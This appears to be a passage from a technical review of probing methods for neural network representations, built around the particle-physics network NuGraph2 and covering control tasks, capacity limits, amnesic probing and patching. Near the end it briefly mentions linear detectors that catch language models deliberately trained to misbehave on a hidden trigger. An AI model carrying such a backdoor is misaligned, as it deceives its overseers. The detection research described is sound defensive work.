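The idea is sound for domain knowledge, but the three test concepts are a poor choice because NuGraph2 could recognise all of them just by learning its labels. The Hex network is a better example. It receives the board as a list of cells that doesn't indicate which ones touch. Lovering and colleagues compared the network's first-layer weights for each cell and found that, late in training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. The network had learned most of the board's geometry from the results of its games.

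A comparable test for NuGraph2 could use a physical law. A charged particle deposits more energy per millimetre as it slows down, so the charge along the last part of a muon's track depends on how far the muon still has to go, not on its starting momentum. An investigator could fit a linear probe to predict the remaining distance for hits in the last 30 centimetres of slow muons' tracks, then test it on muons that started much faster. The score would be the average squared error, since distance is a number, not a class. A probe that relied on the typical length of slow muons' tracks should fail on the faster ones, while one that relied on the law should still work. Success would show only that the representation follows this relation for muons in one detector.

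Whether NuGraph2 resembles a foundation model depends more on how useful it is. A good test would use a varied list of concepts chosen in advance, including some that NuGraph2 has no obvious reason to encode, and count how many labelled examples a probe needs for each. For muons and pions, the investigator could fit a probe to NuGraph2's representations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled tracks, and train a new network on the raw hits from the same tracks. If the probe needed only a tenth as many labels to reach the same loss, NuGraph2 would reduce the labelling needed, as people expect a foundation model to do. The collider study that attached a linear layer to frozen particle vectors takes a similar approach.

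Evidence on whether what these networks learn carries over to different data is mixed. Aurisano and colleagues take the MIP labels that NuGraph2 gave to a real cosmic-ray track as a sign that what it learned from simulation carries over to real data, but this is one track in one event. However, NuGraph3's semantic score dropped sharply when Nayak and colleagues rescaled the charge and width of the hits. A foundation model for neutrino physics would also have to work on detectors with different wire spacings and noise. Fitting the same probes to frozen NuGraph2 representations of events from ICARUS, another liquid-argon detector at Fermilab, would test this more directly than testing more concepts in MicroBooNE data.

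## Whether the probe itself learned the concept

A probe is trained separately on its own labels, so a good score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. For example, because any subset of the data can serve as a concept, an investigator could sort NuGraph2's hits into two groups by coin toss and test the network for that "concept". A flexible enough probe could learn to tell the groups apart, even though the network contains no information about the coin tosses.

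### How many splits a linear boundary can make

There are 2^N ways to sort N points into group A and group B. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of these splits that a flat boundary through the origin can make in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) proves the formula for points in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. In three dimensions, for example, no three points can share a plane with the origin.

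With d = 3, a boundary can make 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 splits of four points. For six points, it can make 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64.

The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) show why four points have two impossible splits. The last point is the sum of the other three, so if those three are on the same side of a boundary through the origin, the last one must be there too. The impossible splits are therefore the one with those three points in group A and the one with only the last point in group A.

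Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every split that was possible for the old points remains possible with the new point on at least one side. The new point can go on either side if some boundary that makes the split passes exactly through it, because a tiny tilt then decides the matter. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

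C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A linear boundary can produce exactly half of all splits when N = 2d, as with the six points in three dimensions. Cover therefore calls 2d its natural separating capacity.

A probe also has a constant, so its boundary doesn't need to pass through the origin. The constant has the same effect as adding one dimension. In three dimensions, a probe with a constant can make all 16 splits of four points and 52 of the 64 splits of six.

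### Wide representations and rare classes

A hit's representation in NuGraph2 has 320 numbers if each of the five blocks has 64 features. With the constant, a two-way linear probe has 321 adjustable numbers, and the formula gives these results for points in general position:

| Number of points | Share of splits that the probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Up to 321 | 100% |
| 600 | 96% |
| 642 | 50% |
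| 700 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% |

The strength of a perfect fit as evidence changes abruptly with the number of labelled hits. With 300 hits, a perfect fit is no evidence, because the probe could have fitted random labels just as well. With 1,000, a perfect fit would be very hard to explain by chance. These thresholds roughly double with 128 features per block.

The risk that the probe itself learned the concept is greatest for concepts that need new annotation. If a physicist marks 50 hits where tracks cross and 50 where they don't, a linear probe can fit those 100 labels perfectly even if the physicist got half of them wrong.

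The same problem can affect rare classes in a large dataset. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 hits are Michel. Giving all 100 the same high score means solving 100 linear equations, which leaves 221 of the probe's 321 parameters free to lower the scores of other hits. The probe probably can't fit all 9,900 of those, but it can fit the Michel hits far better than the network's representation of the concept justifies. Hits from the same electron also resemble each other, so 100 hits from ten electrons may constrain the probe little more than ten independent hits would.

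### Held-out data

The usual protection is to score the probe on examples it was not fitted to. Cover also studied how well training points determine the answer for a new point. A new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training points put it in group A and others put it in group B. With six training points in three dimensions and boundaries through the origin, a new point is ambiguous for 12 of the 32 splits that such boundaries can produce. In high dimensions, a new point is still ambiguous for about 11% of these splits when there are ten times as many training points as dimensions.

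If the labels are arbitrary, a probe can do no better than guess on new examples, and its loss may be much higher than that of guessing. When a boundary fits the training data perfectly, multiplying all the weights by ten reduces the training loss further, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. A new example misclassified by a score of 2 has a two-way loss of ln(1 + e²) = 2.13, which rises to 20 after the multiplication. With a proper split between training and test data, memorisation therefore tends to make a concept look harder to decode than it is. A penalty on large weights reduces this effect.

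For NuGraph2, a proper split between training and test data keeps all the hits of an event together. Hits from one particle are so alike that splitting by hit makes the test too easy. An investigator can measure how much easier by giving every particle a random label that all its hits share. With a split by event, no probe can beat guessing on average, because it has not seen the test particles or their labels. If a probe beats guessing with a split by hit, its margin over guessing measures how much it gains from recognising individual particles.

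### Control tasks

Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't help if the same features recur in both. Language is the clearest case, because most words in a test set also appear in the training set. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real 45 parts of speech, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. These are their results for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

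| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the ordinary linear probe memorised a great deal. Making the probes smaller barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off parts of it during training, but it did not reliably help.

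The large nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

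*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language, since they always give "love" the same tag even though it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The likely fault is the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels, since one that clearly identifies each word makes any mapping from words to labels easier to learn.

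*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the comparison with a single measurement, the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. The probe's complexity adds to that length, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of words scores badly even if it makes no mistakes.

The hits NuGraph2 processes don't recur as words do, but an investigator could group them into types that do by dividing charge and width into ten ranges each, then give each of the 100 combinations a random label. If 80% of the labels are "track", guessing gives a loss of 0.50. If a probe reaches a loss of 0.10 on the real track labels and 0.42 on the random ones, it has improved on guessing by 0.40 and 0.08 respectively. The difference of 0.32 is the equivalent of selectivity.

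*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a second kind of control that would suit NuGraph2 well. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will help the model. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at each position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but destroys any other pattern. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

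The equivalent for track separation would be to shuffle MIP and HIP labels among hits with nearly the same charge. A probe that did no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would have learned only that protons deposit more charge.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A network can make a concept easier to decode without learning anything. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training, when all its weights were random. The probe error was 8% on the input and fell to 2% after the random layers. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A nonlinear step like this produces new combinations of the pixels, some of which happen to be useful to a linear probe.

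If the same probe does almost as well on an untrained copy of the network, training contributed little to the result. This comparison is especially important for NuGraph2 because message passing mixes in information from neighbouring hits whatever the weights are. The loss for tracks might also fall over the first two steps in an untrained copy. If so, part of the drop in the trained network would come from the graph rather than from what the network learned.

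Suppose guessing gives a track-detection loss of 0.50, and the same linear probe gets 0.40 on the four original measurements, 0.25 on the untrained network's second step, and 0.10 on the trained network's second step. Then 0.10 of the improvement was available in the measurements, 0.15 came from the architecture, and 0.15 came from training. One untrained network may be unusually good or bad by chance, so the investigator should average the loss over several.

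Training can add something even when probe scores are similar. Hewitt and Liang tested a network that had ELMo's trained word vectors but random weights in the layers above them. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy on real tags, nearly the same as on ELMo's second layer. On random tags it reached 75.7%, compared with 65.2% on that layer. The probe on the untrained layers seems to have depended more on recognising individual words, so the trained layer must have supplied something else.

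The probe on raw inputs addresses a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". As Ivanova and colleagues explain, a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the eye, but this wouldn't mean that the eye recognises objects. The raw-input probe shows how much of a concept was already easy to read before the network did any processing.

In a graph network, the four measurements of one hit are too weak a baseline for the later steps, because the representations at those steps also include information from other hits. A fairer baseline would add the average charge, width and relative position of all the hits within reach after the same number of steps. These averages require no training to compute, and they give the probe some of the same information about surrounding hits. If NuGraph2's representations barely outperform this baseline, the network has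 added little to what simple averages provide.

### Testing many concepts

Luck becomes a problem when an investigator tries many concepts and reports the best ones. The five labels allow 90 two-group questions, which makes 540 tests over six stages. If a network contained no relevant information and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 27 tests would still succeed.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/540, or about 0.00009, so a result would have to be 3.7 standard errors better than guessing instead of 1.6. This is stricter than necessary because the 540 results come from the same few probes and so overlap heavily.

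A better method is to shuffle the labels among particles, repeat the whole analysis and record the best of the 540 results. After doing this 1,000 times, the investigator can accept a result from the real labels if it beats the best shuffled result in at least 95% of the repetitions. It also helps to search for concepts in one half of the events and confirm them in the other.

### Trying every split

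A meaningless concept can pass all of these checks. Suppose NuGraph2's five classes form five separate clumps in the latent space. A linear probe can split five points in general position in 320 dimensions into any two groups, so it can decode all 15 ways of dividing the classes in two. It would separate HIP and diffuse hits from the other three classes as reliably as it separates tracks from everything else. The result would hold on new events and far exceed any control, but it wouldn't show that the network represents HIP and diffuse hits as a single category.

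Neuroscientists have a systematic way to deal with this. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons while monkeys responded to four images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. The resulting eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers tested all 35 splits, not only those that made sense to them, such as one set of rules against the other.

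They tested each split in two ways. Ordinary decoding fits a linear classifier to examples from all eight conditions and tests it on new examples from the same conditions. The carry-over test, which they call cross-condition generalization performance, fits the classifier to some of the conditions and tests it on the others. For example, a classifier trained only on rewarded trials to distinguish the two sets of rules might be tested on unrewarded trials.

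*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates the idea with red and blue triangles and circles. Suppose three numbers represent each picture:

| Picture | Colour | Shape | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Red circle | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Blue triangle | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

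A linear classifier fitted to all four pictures can separate triangles from circles. It can also use the third number to separate the red triangle and blue circle from the other two, although this grouping seems pointless.

Now fit a classifier to the two red pictures only. It is the same classifier for both groupings, since each puts the red triangle on one side and the red circle on the other. If its boundary lies halfway between them, its score is

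0.6 × third number − (shape − 0.5)

which is 0.68 for the red triangle and −0.68 for the red circle. The blue triangle scores 0.32 and the blue circle −0.32. The classifier is therefore right about the shape of both blue pictures and wrong about both in the pointless grouping. Both concepts are decodable, but only shape carries over.

Bernardi and colleagues found this contrast in an artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. A linear classifier could decode all 35 splits almost perfectly from the network's 100-unit second hidden layer. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report carried over better than chance. This is strong evidence that decodability alone can't identify the concepts around which a network has organised its representations, and that carry-over sometimes can.

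The monkeys' neurons gave a similar result. Classifiers could decode most of the 35 splits in all three brain areas, but few carried over. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, classifiers identified the current set of rules about 90% of the time, but carry-over was at chance.

Bernardi and colleagues also report that carry-over for the rules was significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding was not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because decoding may have fallen too. In the hippocampus, for example, measured carry-over fell by 0.107 and measured decoding by 0.069, but the margin of error for decoding was nearly three times as large.

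More recent work on monkeys suggests that carry-over can develop with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished two contexts for one set of colours did not at first do so consistently for another set. By the end of learning, a classifier fitted to one set also worked on the other. In artificial networks, the result can vary between training runs. When Bernardi and colleagues trained networks by reward on a simulation of the monkeys' task, only some runs reproduced the main features of the brain recordings, so an investigator should test more than one trained network.

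NuGraph2's existing labels are enough for a carry-over test of tracks. The investigator would leave out one track class and one other class, fit a probe to the remaining three, and test it on the two left out. For example, a probe trained to separate MIP from shower and Michel hits would be tested on separating HIP from diffuse hits. Tracks allow six such tests, as does each of the other nine ways to group two classes against three. If tracks carried over much better than the other nine groupings, the network would represent MIP and HIP as related, not just as two separate classes that a probe can combine.

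The test would be most informative before the last stage, because training on five labels may have pushed the classes equally far apart by then. If so, no grouping can carry over, and a boundary that separates MIP from the shower and Michel classes would treat HIP and diffuse hits alike. The investigator should also run the test on the original measurements, because muon and proton hits might already resemble each other there.

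### What the NuGraph2 study reports

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list current standards for research with probes. They include reporting control tasks, using the simplest probe that will do, following trends across layers, and checking that results are stable across random seeds and data splits. They also advise comparing probes with others fitted to random representations. Voetberg and colleagues meet some of these standards:

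| Safeguard | What it guards against | In the NuGraph2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probe | A probe that does most of the work itself | Yes |
| Held-out data | Memorised hits | Yes, through cross-validation |
| Split by event | Recognition of individual particles | Not reported |
| Control task | Memorised features that recur | Not reported |
| Untrained network | Improvement due to the architecture | Not reported |
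| Raw inputs | Concepts that were easy from the start | Not reported, though the encoder stage is a partial substitute |
| Correction for many tests | Lucky results | Not reported, but less important with three concepts |
| Carry-over | Arbitrary groupings | Not reported |

The probes probably did not memorise their labels, because a two-way linear probe has only 321 adjustable numbers and NuGraph2's training data are plentiful. Suppose the probes learned from 1,000 events with five particles in each. Even if all the hits of a particle counted as a single point, there would be 5,000 points, nearly eight times the probe's capacity of 642. The probe could not fit random labels for that many particles. NuGraph2's own decoder, which is also linear, labels about 95% of hits correctly, so the final representations almost certainly distinguish tracks from other hits.

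The reply is weaker for Michel electrons, since 1,000 events might contain only a few dozen of them, and weaker still for new concepts with 50 or 100 hand-made labels. It also doesn't address how much the architecture contributes. Voetberg and colleagues interpret the falling curves as a measure of how quickly the network identifies each concept, but more data would not show whether an untrained network's curves fall in the same way. Testing this would require six more probes for each untrained copy, but no new labels.

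## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A low probe loss invites an argument with three steps:

1. A probe attached at stage *k* predicts concept C well on new examples.
2. Therefore the representations at stage *k* carry information about C.
3. Therefore the network computes its output with the help of C.

Inferring 2 from 1 is reasonable if the probe passes the usual controls, although it may have detected something that merely accompanies C. Inferring 3 from 2 is not valid, as NuGraph2's last stage shows. With 64 features per block, each hit has a representation of 320 numbers. Softmax depends only on the differences between the five class scores, so the semantic decoder responds to at most four directions in this space, and the filter decoder responds to one more. Moving a representation along any of the other 315 directions changes neither output. A probe can read all 320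 numbers, so it may find a concept that cannot affect the predictions.

This counting argument works only at the last stage, because the message-passing steps after the earlier stages are nonlinear. At the earlier stages, only experiments can show whether the network uses a concept.

### Properties that the task made useless

In an early experiment, reported in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for a task and then probed for it. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained only on these pairs couldn't use tense to choose between the answers. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

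They then fitted probes to distinguish past tense from present tense. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. High probe accuracy therefore did not show that the task required tense.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When networks trained on the whole collection started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, past-tense and mixed training gave similar accuracies, 63.1% and 63.8%.

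The rule for recognising tense agreed with the probe's labels in only 89% of cases, so the selection probably included some present-tense sentences by mistake. A second experiment avoided this problem by using strings of the letters a and b. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks performed the task equally well but retained less information about the c.

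A network with spare capacity can therefore keep information that it doesn't need. NuGraph2 may have plenty of room for such information, since it has 320 numbers per hit and only five particle classes to distinguish. These experiments show that a probe can find a property that the task doesn't require. The trained network's output could still depend on that property by accident, and an investigator has to change the representations to find out whether it does.

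### Removing a concept

Amnesic probing removes a concept from the representations and lets the rest of the network continue from there. If w is the direction that a two-class linear probe uses, the edited representation is

h_new = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 4, w · w is 2, and h_new is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Every edited representation has h_new · w = 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the classes. A new probe might still find the concept along another direction, so the investigator fits one, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing.

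Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They edited its last layer, where each word has 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
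|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The best evidence of use is for parts of speech, because removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and removing any 738 destroys nearly everything. Phrase boundaries are the counterexample to step 3, because a probe could read them much better than by guessing (which gives about 59%), yet removing them did no harm.

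Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. This finding is less convincing because accuracy depends partly on how easy the labels are to guess. Always guessing the most common label is right 11% of the time for grammatical relations and 86% for types of name. When the six properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on guessing, the rank correlation with the damage is 0.77. The damage also follows the number of removed directions exactly, so six properties are too few to show how closely readability and use are related in general.

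The words in this test were visible to BERT, which made them easy to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, BERT's accuracy was about 57%, and removing information about phrase boundaries lowered it by about one percentage point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to work out a word from its context.

When the words were visible, a probe could read the 12 parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11. When the words were hidden, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. This matters for stage curves because the stage where a concept is easiest to read is not necessarily where the network depends on it most.

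BERT could also rebuild what the team removed. When they erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers but left the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn in their November 2026 review that an unchanged output doesn't prove that a network ignores a concept. The network may hold another copy of the concept or reach the same answer in another way. A changed output can also mislead if the removal damaged other concepts.

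### Changing a concept

An investigator can also replace information instead of removing it. Activation patching copies part of the network's representation of one input into its computation for another. If the output moves towards the first input's answer, the copied part affects the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in an image network that counts up to ten black shapes. The network divides a picture into patches and represents each one separately. In one test, they copied a square's representation from a picture with two shapes over the same square's representation in a picture with only that square. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such representations. In the last layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying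 the square's representation had no effect.

The last-layer result makes sense if the network takes its answer from the class token. Once the patches have passed information to that token, anything they still contain no longer affects the answer. The middle-layer result is more surprising, because it shows that a concept can affect the output even when a linear probe barely detects it. But when Huang and Chang tried pictures with three or four shapes, patching often failed to restore the full count, so the middle-layer patches seem to carry only partial information about it.

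A probe's direction may also mix features that matter with others that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's truthfulness probe into thousands of smaller features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe was sensitive to changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. But when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the first two figures were much closer, at 12% and 9%.

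### Measuring correlated concepts together

The effect of changing a representation is harder to interpret when several concepts occur together, because altering one may alter the others. ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, divides a layer's variance among the concepts and the network's target label without changing the representation.

The method first looks for a direction in the latent space and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and searches for the next, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it did not explain:

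share of concept *k* = (variance credited to *k*, summed over all pairs) / (total variance of the layer)

These shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

Suppose that NuGraph2's representations vary along one such direction, and that a hit's position along it has a correlation of 0.8 with belonging to a track and 0.5 with lying on a straight line with its neighbours. The two concepts have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Measured separately, they explain 0.8² = 64% and 0.5² = 25% of the variance along this direction. Together they also explain

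(0.64 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = 64%

so straightness adds almost nothing. ICON would credit tracks with 64% and straightness with about 0.1%. If the direction accounts for 30% of the layer's variance, tracks receive a share of about 19% of the whole layer.

The percentages depend heavily on the ranking. If straightness had been ranked first, it would have received 25% and tracks 39%. The data cannot determine which ranking is right, and Rane and colleagues chose theirs to limit false alarms.

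ICON was informative in networks that had learned a shortcut. In the skin-cancer experiment, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with a microscope-lens artefact in between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. At the output, the artefact's share of the variance credited to the concepts and diagnoses rose from about zero to 43%. Even the network trained without the artefact encoded it in early layers, because it was visible in the test pictures, but filtered it out by the last few layers. In a network that had learned the shortcut, the artefact remained at the output. Following a concept to the output therefore gives better evidence that the network uses it than finding it at one layer.

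They also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to the participants' sex. A new network trained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reached only 53% accuracy, which supports this explanation.

In a network that estimates age from brain scans, employment status scored just behind age on linear probes, and several other concepts also scored well. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age and almost none to the other concepts. Rane and colleagues checked six of the other concepts by choosing test groups in which the concept was no longer related to age. The network's average error was 2.89 years, and the error in each group was within 0.07 years of that. They couldn't build such a group for employment status because the youngest participants included no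 retired people, but a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the prediction once age and the other concepts were accounted for.

A network may still use a concept that has a small ICON share, because a feature can matter to the output while explaining little of the variance, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small network. This may be true of NuGraph2's rare Michel hits. ICON also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

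### A proposed test: erasing tracks from NuGraph2

Voetberg and colleagues probed NuGraph2 without altering its representations, so their results leave open whether it uses what the probes read. By the last step, it must distinguish tracks from other hits to label them correctly. The more interesting question is whether steps three to five depend on the track information that a probe can read after step two, where the track curve levels off. The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment:

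1. **Find the directions.** Using events that NuGraph2 did not train on, fit a two-class probe for tracks to the representations after step two. Remove its direction and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing on further events.
2. **Check what remains.** Fit a five-output probe to the edited representations and compute the track-detection and track-separation losses. The first should be close to guessing and the second should not have risen.
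3. **Rerun the network.** Edit every hit in all three planes at once, then let NuGraph2 complete the remaining steps. If neighbouring hits were left unedited, their messages could restore the concept immediately.
4. **Repeat the removal.** In a second version, also erase tracks after steps three and four, fitting each new set of directions to the representations that the previous removal produced.
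5. **Compare with controls.** Remove equally many random directions that carry a similar amount of variance. Also erase the nine other groupings of two classes against three, such as HIP and diffuse against the rest.

The second item matters because a two-class probe can miss tracks that a five-output probe finds. Suppose that MIP hits lie at −1 on some axis, HIP hits at 1 and all other hits at 0. No single cut on this axis separates tracks (MIP and HIP hits) from the rest, but a five-output probe can distinguish all three groups. Erasing the axis would also remove the difference between MIP and HIP. In this example, the network has no separate track concept to erase, only two particle classes that a probe can combine.

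The fourth item is necessary because NuGraph2 gives each step the hit's original measurements again, so step three could recompute which hits belong to tracks. In the design of Aurisano and colleagues, each step computes the nexus nodes' features from the hits, so these nodes need no separate treatment. The five class blocks offer another way around the removal, because even if the MIP and HIP blocks lost all track information, low scores from the shower, Michel and diffuse blocks would still indicate a track.

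Suppose that NuGraph2 normally gives 2% of track hits a non-track label. If erasing the track concept raised this to 15%, while removing random directions raised it to 3% and erasing the other groupings to 6%, the later steps would very probably depend on the track directions. If erasing the other groupings also raised it to 15%, the network would need information about the classes in general rather than about tracks in particular. If the figure stayed at 2% and a probe could read tracks again after step three, the network would have rebuilt the concept.

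The opposite test would add the concept to hits that lack it. For a shower hit with representation h, the investigator could set its position along a track direction v (scaled to length 1) to the average for track hits:

h_new = h + [(average h of track hits − h) · v] v

If the change makes NuGraph2 much more likely to label the hit MIP or HIP than a random change of equal size does, this direction can influence the output. This test measures the effect of a realistic step, while TCAV's sensitivity score estimates the effect of a tiny one. The main risk is that the new representation combines a shower's surroundings with a track's signal in a way that never occurs in real events.

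### Training on a concept instead of measuring it

When a probe reads a concept poorly, it is tempting to add the probe's loss to the network's training. The results of Grizzi and colleagues show the risk. This table compares their decoder for the mix of classes in each event (the count decoder) with their four extra input features. The last two columns follow from precision and recall, for every 100 true Michel hits:

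| Version of NuGraph2 | Michel precision | Michel recall | Correct Michel labels | False Michel labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.75 | 75 | 50 |
| With count decoder | 0.48 | 0.68 | 68 | 74 |
| With four extra features | 0.64 | 0.78 | 78 | 44 |

The count decoder made matters worse for every class, and most of all for Michel electrons. Grizzi and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two losses. Training with both minimises

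L_total = L_semantic + λ L_count

where λ sets the weight of the count loss. Each update moves the network's weights against the gradient of this sum. Suppose that the network has two weights, and that the gradients are (1, 0) for the semantic loss and (−1.5, 1) for the count loss. With λ = 1 the sum is (−0.5, 1), so the update raises the first weight and the semantic loss goes up. With λ = 0.5 the sum is (0.25, 0.5), and the semantic loss falls, but only a quarter as fast as it would without the count decoder. Lowering the weight of the count loss did help slightly in the experiment. The explanation is plausible, but Grizzi and colleagues don't report measuring the angle between the gradients.

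A probe leaves the network frozen, so it cannot change the representations. Because the count decoder did change them, its failure is not evidence that the original representations lacked information about class counts.

The experiment also does not test whether NuGraph2 uses class counts. It compares networks with different training, which may differ in many ways besides the concept being tested. A test of use would keep one trained network fixed and change only the information about counts. Similarly, the success of the extra features shows that they help during training, but not whether the finished network relies on them. To test this for the straightness features, for example, an investigator could shuffle their values among hits and see how many more Michel hits the network mislabels.

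A probe could help decide which experiment to try. If the Michel loss were high after the encoder and stayed high, it would be sensible to try better inputs or a different message-passing design. Training would still be needed to test whether either change helped. Grizzi and colleagues, however, found their successful features by looking at pictures of events, where they noticed straight tracks and isolated hits with many edges.

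### When a plain probe is enough

Testing whether a network uses a concept takes much more work than probing for it. The track test needs repeated rounds of fitting, several reruns of the network and at least ten controls, and its result may still be ambiguous. A probe needs only stored representations and a single layer of weights. It therefore makes sense to run probes on many concepts and reserve interventions for the few that matter. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal tests. They also consider probes suitable for comparing layers and for checking whether a network encodes sensitive information, but not for showing that it uses a concept.

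Some purposes don't require the network to use the concept. Barez and colleagues describe linear detectors for language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. The detectors separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who wants a warning only needs the signal to be present. Similarly, a physicist who wants to separate muons from pions using NuGraph2's frozen representations only needs a distinction that a new classifier can read, whether or not NuGraph2 used it.

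If a linear probe trained on plenty of examples does no better than guessing, the concept is not linearly readable at that stage. Later nonlinear steps may still extract what the probe misses, as the counting network's middle layers suggest, so Elazar and colleagues' claim that a network can't use information a probe fails to find is too strong for early stages. The claim is much safer just before NuGraph2's semantic decoder, which is itself linear. If a five-output probe can't separate Michel hits from MIP hits there, adjusting the decoder's weights won't fix the labels, and the representations have to improve instead.
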